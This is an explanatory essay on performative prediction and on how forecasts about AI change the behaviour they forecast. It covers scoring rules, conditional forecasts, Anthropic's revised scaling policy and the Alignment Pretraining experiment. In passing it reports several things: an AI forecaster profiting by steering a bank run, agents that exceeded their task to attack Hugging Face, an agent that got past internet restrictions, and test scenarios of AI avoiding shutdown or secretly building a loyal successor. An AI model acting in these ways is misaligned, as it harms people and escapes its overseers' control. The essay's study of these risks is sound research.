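A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can publish a forecast, see what happens and revise it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this process in machine learning, where developers regularly refit their models to new data. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

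Suppose the forecaster in the government example publishes a forecast each year, and each new forecast equals the risk that resulted from the previous one. Starting from 40%, the next forecasts are 16%, 30%, 22% and 27%, and they approach 25%. But if the government's chance of acting is 5p instead of 2p, the forecasts after 40% are 10%, 25%, 10%, 25% and so on. They never reach 16%, even though a forecast of 16% would be self-consistent.

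The difference is in how strongly the government reacts. When its chance of acting is 2p, raising the forecast by 10 points lowers the risk by 6, so each error is smaller than the last. When the chance is 5p, the same change lowers the risk by 15 points until action is certain, and the correction overshoots. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

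Here ε measures how far the outcomes shift when the model changes. β measures how quickly the slope of the loss, or penalty for errors, can change, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. For a single probability with a squared-error penalty, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that a change in the forecast always moves the resulting probability by less than the forecast moved.

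A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. For a single probability, the stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss after people have reacted. A stable model may not be optimal, which Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a coin that responds to predictions. In one version, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, because 70% + 5% = 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.188. A forecast of about 83% makes the chance of heads only about 77%, so it is wrong by about 7 points, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183. This is because the higher forecast makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

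When forecasts have little influence, a stable forecast, meaning one that stays correct after people react to it, is close to the forecast with the lowest loss. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable forecast can also have the highest loss of all. Suppose an event's probability is 50% plus six-tenths of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Repeatedly refitting the forecast to outcomes leads to 50%, which is correct but has an expected squared error of 0.25, the worst of any forecast. Forecasting the event as certain makes it 80% likely and has an expected squared error of 0.20. The government would still be better off with the 50% forecast, because it can rely on that number. A low loss in this setting is a sign that the event was easy to predict, and the forecaster may have made it easier by influencing the outcome.

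### Payments that reward moving the outcome

The same conflict affects proper scoring rules, which normally give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores higher. Under mild assumptions about how people react, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

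In the government example, where the chance of action is 2p, the quadratic rule gives the self-consistent forecast of 25% an expected score of 0.625. A forecaster who publishes 32% raises the government's chance of acting to 64%. This lowers the risk to 21%, and the expected score is 0.645. The forecaster loses a little by exaggerating and gains more by making the disaster less likely, because an unlikely event is easier to predict. For this rule, the size of the most profitable exaggeration satisfies

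p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the change in the resulting probability per unit change in the forecast. In the example this is −0.6 × (0.32 − 0.5), or about 11 points. The incentive disappears when the forecast has no influence, and also at 50%, where the score is the same whether or not the event happens.

The exaggeration happens to reduce the danger here, but in other cases it would create one. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an AI system that tells newspaper readers how likely a bank run is. The readers' reaction gives

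f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% have the same expected score, 0.82, so the system has no incentive to choose the forecast that would probably avoid a bank run. The highest expected score, 0.89, comes from forecasting a run as certain, which leads readers to act in ways that make a run about 95% likely. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that only make predictions because they think these would be safer than systems that pursue goals. This example suggests that such a system could still do harm if its developers rewarded it for accuracy without regard to its influence on events.

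We don't know how large the errors would be in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated nearly a thousand random situations with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the highest-scoring report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10, where the greatest possible distance is about 1.4. The simulated forecaster knew exactly how people would react, and a real forecaster with only a vague idea would find those reactions harder to exploit.

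For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the best-paid report as close to self-consistency as they like. But these rules penalize errors near some probabilities far more than errors near others, so a forecaster might earn millions of dollars for being careful when the probability is near 67% and only a few cents when it is near 50%. They also prove that no rule can do this for events with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead proposes a rule that uses audits to remove the reward for manipulation.

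Another approach is to stop paying for predictability. If q is the probability that results from the forecast, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the forecaster's mistake, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests estimating the second term from repeated outcomes and subtracting it from the penalty. The penalty then depends only on the mistake, so the forecaster's best report in the government example is 25%. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, which a newspaper can get by forecasting traffic every morning but nobody can get for a treaty that two countries sign once. The method would also leave a forecaster indifferent between reporting 10% and 90% in the rival-country example.

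A developer can also train an AI forecaster by repeatedly refitting it to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, without rewarding it for changing those outcomes. If this process converges, it reaches a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on the starting forecast. In the bank-run example, refitting from 50% leads to 10%, while refitting from 70% leads to 90%.

### Why an honest adviser may understate the problem

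Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that an adviser who is unsure how strongly the decision-maker will react can have reason to publish a biased forecast. This is true even if the adviser has no stake in the outcome and wants only to keep the expected squared error small.

Suppose inflation will be 6% if the central bank does nothing, and the bank's target is 2%. The bank is equally likely to do nothing or to reduce inflation by however much the forecast exceeds the target. The table compares two forecasts.

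| Forecast | Inflation if the bank does nothing | Inflation if it reacts | Average inflation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.67% | 6% | 3.33% | 4.67% | 1.78 |
| 4.4% | 6% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 1.60 |

The forecast of 4.67% is correct on average, but the forecast of 4.4% has a smaller expected squared error. A higher forecast widens the gap between the two possible outcomes because the bank, if it reacts, reacts more strongly. To narrow that gap, the adviser accepts a forecast that is too low on average.

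If θ is what inflation would be without action, and the strength of the bank's reaction has mean μ and variance τ², the average error is

τ² / [τ² + (1 + μ)²] × (θ − target)

In the example, μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25, so the bias is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 percentage points. The bias vanishes if τ² is zero, because an adviser who knows how the bank will react can allow for it exactly. The formula assumes the bank takes the forecast at face value. If the bank instead understands the adviser's strategy and works backwards to θ, the bias remains, and no stable arrangement between the two exists if the bank's reaction is too uncertain.

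Central banks appear to respond to forecasts when making decisions. Wieland and Wolters find that such a response explains the interest rates of the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank quite well. The Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts have been too high on average over some long periods and too low over others. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, a forecast one point higher tended to be followed by inflation about one point higher, but by the mid-2000s higher forecasts tended to be followed by lower inflation. Earlier researchers blamed irrationality or a preference for erring on one side. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model can explain both the bias and the change in this relationship, but this is weak support for the model, since it can produce a wide range of patterns depending on assumptions about the Federal Reserve that they haven't estimated.

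A similar adviser on AI risk who is unsure whether a government will react might publish a figure closer to the level the government considers acceptable. A reader who assumes an independent adviser must be unbiased would then underestimate the danger.

### Acting on a forecast that already assumes the action

Feedback can also remove the information a policymaker wants from a forecast. Suppose the risk from AI without new controls is either 5% or 20%, and the government doesn't know which. Light controls would reduce 5% to 1%, and strict controls would reduce 20% to 1%. If forecasters trust the government to choose correctly, they will publish 1% in both cases. The government then can't tell which controls it needs, and if it takes 1% as a sign that none are necessary, the forecast will be wrong.

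Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined this circularity in 1997, in a model of a central bank that relies on professional inflation forecasts. As Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu report, they argued that there may be no equilibrium in which such forecasts are informative, because the forecasters need to know what the bank will do, while the bank needs their forecasts to decide what to do. A central bank with its own data can partly avoid this problem, but a government that depends on outsiders for its knowledge of AI is less able to.

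A forecast that guides policy well can look useless afterwards. If a central bank, on average, fully corrects any departure from its 2% target, inflation will average 2% whatever the forecast was. Someone comparing past forecasts with past inflation will find no relation between them, even though the bank relied on the forecasts to keep inflation at 2%.

A forecast can stay correct when people react to it if it predicts what would happen without their reaction. A government can use a forecast of 5% or 20% without controls to decide which controls it needs, just as a central bank can use a forecast of 6% inflation with no change in policy to see how far it is from its target. If the bank then acts and inflation turns out to be 4%, the forecast will look two points too high to anyone who forgets that it assumed no action.

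### Publishing one forecast for each action

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing conditional forecasts so that a warning doesn't become wrong when people act on it. In the government example, the forecaster would publish a risk of 40% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. Both numbers stay correct however likely the government is to act, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess that likelihood or lower the warning in anticipation of the government's response.

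Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast can be correct even when no single forecast would be. In their simplified example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. Any single forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and any other leads to many, so either forecast is wrong. But a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct, and it leads policymakers to impose distancing.

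It can be proved that, if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast for every action is guaranteed only when the published forecast can affect the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome have no common cause.

Publishing a forecast can change the circumstances in which a government acts, which matters when a policy and its outcome share a common cause. In the earlier example of a pause on AI training, the risk given a pause depended on how often Congress passed one without a shock. If a published forecast made pauses without a shock more common, the conditional forecast would change even though a pause had the same effect as before. A forecast of the risk if someone imposed a pause would stay the same.

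Reactions from other readers of the forecast are harder to deal with. Suppose AI companies see the 40% forecast for a world without government action and take precautions of their own, which reduce the risk by a quarter of whatever figure they read. If the published forecast is p, the risk without government action is 40% − p/4, and the forecast matches the risk only when p is 32%. The forecaster no longer has to guess how the government will respond, but still has to work out how the companies will.

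The forecaster could add these responses to the conditions. Take the rival country again, and suppose it reacts as before if the government imposes no cap on compute. The risk of disaster without a cap is 10% if the rival holds back and 50% if it races. These two forecasts are correct whatever the rival reads. But the government controls only the cap, so it has to weight them by the chance of a race, and for that chance both 10% and 90% are self-consistent:

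0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%

If the risk with a cap is 20% whatever the rival does, a forecast of 14% without a cap favours leaving compute uncapped, and a forecast of 46% favours a cap. Since both numbers are correct, the forecaster's choice between them decides the policy. If the government reads 46% and imposes the cap, nobody will find out whether 14% would also have been right.

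The forecaster must also want to publish correct conditional forecasts, and the earlier example of solar and wind energy showed that a forecaster can benefit from lying about the rejected option. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't, in general, prevent forecasters from steering decisions this way, even when a correct forecast exists for every action.

Forecasters can sometimes keep third parties from reacting. Some Covid-19 forecasters forecast only a short way ahead so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the result. This works better for forecasting next month's cyberattacks than for forecasting the effects of a compute cap over five years. For longer forecasts, forecasters can share their numbers privately with the government. The rival and the companies can then respond only to what the government does, and those responses belong in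 the effect forecast anyway. However, outside experts can't check a private forecast before the government acts on it.

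## Where have AI forecasts changed the behaviour they forecast?

The previous section used invented examples of governments and rivals reacting to forecasts. To show that a real forecast changed an actor's behaviour, we need evidence that the actor knew about the forecast and then behaved differently, and that nothing else explains the change equally well.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a company would delay a model with probability 30% if nobody published a warning and 60% if somebody did. If the company reads the warning and delays, the chance that the warning made the difference is

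(60% − 30%) / 60% = 50%

assuming that a warning never prevents a delay. But if a security breach the week before had already raised the chance of a delay to 54%, the same calculation gives only 10%. An outsider would see the company read a warning and then delay in both cases.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, China steals the leading US company's model early in 2027 and ends up only a few months behind. The company then finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing, and AI systems take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design that works.

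Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained its two endings in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He and his co-authors thought the race ending was more likely, but they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier than it should in the good ending they published.

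*AI 2027* was meant to reach a wide audience, because a story makes the danger feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the scenario's website, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. US Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

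There is good evidence that a senior official knew the scenario, but none that it made the government race harder or slow down. Some critics say the scenario encourages the race it warns about. A reader could conclude from it that a lead of a few months over China will decide the future, and in its good ending the American AI is safe and the Chinese one isn't. Vance's answer might seem to support these critics, but he had already argued against heavy regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. The government also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in December 2025, which officials would have been unlikely to do if the scenario had convinced them that a few months' lead was decisive.

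The scenario's effect on individuals is more plausible. Lifland says people are entering AI safety because of it, and people can usually say why they changed careers. However, this is his impression, and he gives no count. He was disappointed that readers focused so much on the year 2027 and that few wrote good alternative scenarios.

### Forecasts about rivals

A company that expects its rivals to keep developing AI can use that forecast to justify doing the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, said the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. In the introduction to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would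 set the pace and the world could become less safe. It says this situation hasn't arisen but "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

The new policy still promises a delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also promises to delay if it needs time to match its competitors' safety measures, provided that all the relevant competitors have strong ones. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that "highly capable" is a very high bar, meaning roughly that a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of a large, top-tier research team.

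Anthropic's argument depends on two conditional forecasts, one about what rivals would do if it paused and one about the risk that would result. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic continues alongside its rivals, 24% if it pauses and they continue, and 8% if they pause too. If w is the chance that they continue, the risk given a pause is

w × 24% + (1 − w) × 8%

With a pause, the risk is below 20% only if w is below 75%. If w is 90%, a pause raises the risk to 22.4%. These numbers are invented, as Anthropic gives none. A critic could argue that w is lower than Anthropic thinks, or that the 24% is wrong. If the race would be slower and safer without Anthropic, a pause would lower the risk whatever the rivals did.

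Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thinks w is high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some companies close to the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity instead of a warning. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

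Williams and Freund respond that a pause could have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. In effect, they argue that w could be lower. Karnofsky expects other companies and governments to ignore such a signal, because tests often can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Anthropic (2026) gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial it supported didn't show that the risk is high either. Karnofsky thinks most people would think a company that paused on such evidence was crying wolf.

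Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a pledge they already doubted Anthropic would honour. They add that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic's forecast about its rivals helped to justify the change, but it probably explains only part of it. The forecast was not new. The first version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, and the second version widened that exception. Karnofsky says he never thought unilateral pledges were a good idea, and gives flaws in the policy's design as the main reason for rewriting it. For example, people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at capability levels that Anthropic's leaders thought the company might well reach within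 two years. He saw no plausible way to provide this in time without stopping development or nearly stopping it. The change affects only future decisions, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

A forecast like Anthropic's could help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose two companies both face the risks in the example, so each will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the other will follow. If both announce that they won't stop alone, each may conclude that the chance is below 25%, and neither will pause. Both forecasts will then be correct, although both companies might have paused if they had expected each other to.

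This can happen only if the rivals' decisions depend on what they expect Anthropic to do. If some rivals would race whatever Anthropic did, as Karnofsky believes, the forecast is true but not self-fulfilling. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. At least some have followed Anthropic before, since eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after it published its first one, and many modelled theirs on it.

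### Forecasts that are also targets

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had announced that date in October 2025, along with a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the research intern goal.

A company's target is at best a forecast conditional on the company continuing to pursue it. An unconditional forecast would also have to allow for the chance that OpenAI slows down.

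Setting a date could make success more likely, because managers can assign staff and chips with the date in mind. But the date may only reflect plans OpenAI already had, in which case it would have made the same progress without the announcement. OpenAI also decides what counts as success. It defined the intern as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it relied on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A company can meet its target by working faster or by accepting a weaker result when the date arrives, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

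Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safety work provides better evidence that targets affect behaviour. He believes the old policy led the company to make its models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. He says researchers prioritised systems that detect and block dangerous requests largely because the policy pressed them to, and that the shared goal helped many departments work together. His claim is more credible because he saw this from the inside and describes how it happened, but he also helped develop the idea of such policies.

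The policy's more demanding goals seemed out of reach and created no similar urgency, but they did create pressure to find that models had not yet reached the capability levels at which the goals would apply. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. A goal that penalises a company for reporting danger can make its risk assessments less reliable.

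Meeting a published goal doesn't show that publishing it helped. Anthropic's first Frontier Safety Roadmap, published with the new policy, listed safety goals for the coming months and years. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had achieved two of them: launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Much of that work was probably under way before the company published the list.

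### The calls to slow down

In 2026 several people in the industry warned that AI systems were beginning to speed up their own development. Calls to slow down followed, including a July letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could hijack large networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

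Amodei also wrote that developers could greatly reduce the risk "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two" and they used the time to make AI safer. He was forecasting the effect of extra time, without estimating how much time any particular slowdown would gain. If dangerous models were two years away at the present pace, developers would have to slow to two-thirds of that pace to gain one year, and to half of it to gain two.

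The AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He and Amodei could agree on when dangerous AI would arrive without a slowdown and still disagree about how long a slowdown is needed.

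Amodei's essay had at least one clear effect. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Altman said he agreed with the essay, and without it, it's hard to explain why he made this particular commitment then. But he also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the company's interest in slowing down predated the essay. Outside evaluators can check what a company does, but their presence doesn't by itself slow the company down.

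Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House later signed an accord with AI companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. The companies had already accepted the idea, so the accord is weak evidence that his forecasts persuaded the government.

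The follow-up essay of 30 November announced changes at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, gaining six weeks for safety work. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Amodei said the six-week delay was proactive and not due to a safety or security risk. If so, Anthropic changed its behaviour because of what it expected to happen.

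The delay has other possible explanations. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that its shares jumped on the news and that it was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The jump doesn't show that Anthropic's managers expected to profit from the announcement, and Amodei called the delays costly. But AI models had breached several companies during tests that year, and those breaches could have led to a delay without any forecast. Even if Amodei's expectations caused the delay, he could have acted on them without publishing them.

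The changes are also small compared with "an extra year or two". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits would add 84 days, and the six-week training delay would bring the total to 126 days, or about four months. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

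Anthropic's delay is a small test of its February forecast that competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. If the forecast was right, they should try to gain ground while Anthropic waits, but if they slow down too, it was too pessimistic. Six weeks may be too short to show which.

OpenAI's own training pauses in 2026 differ because they followed incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, which the company announced in August after finding that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The announcement came several weeks before Amodei's first essay, so the essay can't have caused that pause. OpenAI paused more widely in September, after the essay, but the Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that had got past restrictions on its internet access during training. Managers may act after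 an incident because it changes what they expect to happen next, but they are then learning from the event and not from a published forecast.

### Models trained on predictions about AI

Language models learn from text that includes many predictions about how AI will behave, and they might come to behave as the text describes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

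The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained a third on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, and a fourth on ordinary text plus documents in which the systems behave well. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

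The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios in which an AI assistant has to choose between a good action and a misaligned one, meaning one that serves goals its developers didn't intend, such as avoiding shutdown. *AI 2027* inspired one of the scenarios. In the story, an AI called Agent-4 secretly builds a successor loyal to itself, and the model has to say whether it would do the same. The researchers wrote training documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

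| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the human cases offer, because the researchers designed the models to differ only in their training text and then measured how each one behaved. They trained each version only once because of the cost, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps, but are very unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%.

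The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Documents about AI behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned actions by only six percentage points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included safety examples. Afterwards, the model trained on extra bad documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But when the bad documents were added only near the end of the initial training, the harm persisted after post-training. The good documents still helped after post-training. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with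 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

The experiment can't show that publishing forecasts makes AI systems dangerous. The researchers removed fiction, news and technical writing about AI along with any forecasts, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The models only chose between two written options, and might have acted differently if they could have carried them out. The researchers also used simpler post-training than leading companies do.

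The amount of text matters too. The researchers trained the third model on about 5.5 billion extra tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If *AI 2027* and everything written about it came to 50 million tokens, that would be less than 1% of the added text, and leading developers train on much larger collections. A single scenario is unlikely to have a measurable effect in this way, though thousands of similar stories might.

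### Should forecasters hold back?

Amodei has argued for care in how people talk about AI risk, and thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes him calling the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A reader who thinks disaster is certain has little reason to try to prevent it, and a company that thinks so might as well keep racing. thezvi objects that Amodei uses the word "doomerism" to dismiss people who are merely more worried than he is. A forecast that disaster will follow if companies keep racing doesn't imply that it's inevitable, and it gives readers a reason to act.

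The case for reshaping a forecast is strongest when more than one forecast would be correct. In the earlier example, publishing either a 10% or a 90% chance that a rival country would race made that forecast correct. A forecaster who chose 10% would be just as accurate as one who chose 90%, and would make a race much less likely.

To influence behaviour with a forecast, the forecaster would usually have to publish a number they don't believe. Suppose they think the risk is 40% but publish 20% to avoid panic. A government that would act on any risk above 30% will then do nothing. And once officials learn that forecasters soften their numbers, they can't tell whether a published 20% is the forecaster's real estimate or a softened 40%.

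Karnofsky faced a similar question about Anthropic's policy. Critics feared that by admitting it wouldn't pause alone, Anthropic would signal to regulators that its safety recommendations were only talk. He replied that this was largely true, because companies weren't going to take all of those measures alone, and that he saw little value in hiding it from regulators. His argument seems right for forecasts too, unless the forecaster has evidence that publishing would cause a specific harm. None of the cases above provides such evidence.

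Forecasters can show readers that a decision could change the outcome without changing their own forecast. *AI 2027* did this by including a second ending, though its authors still thought the first was more likely.

Concern about what AI systems learn is also a poor reason to withhold forecasts, because developers choose the training text and can remove a forecast from it or add examples of AI behaving well. In the experiment, adding such examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. Many of the examples described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the models could learn good behaviour from text that discussed the danger openly.

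Some details are better left out of any text that a model might read. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when people are watching. Forecasters can leave out such details without changing their probabilities.
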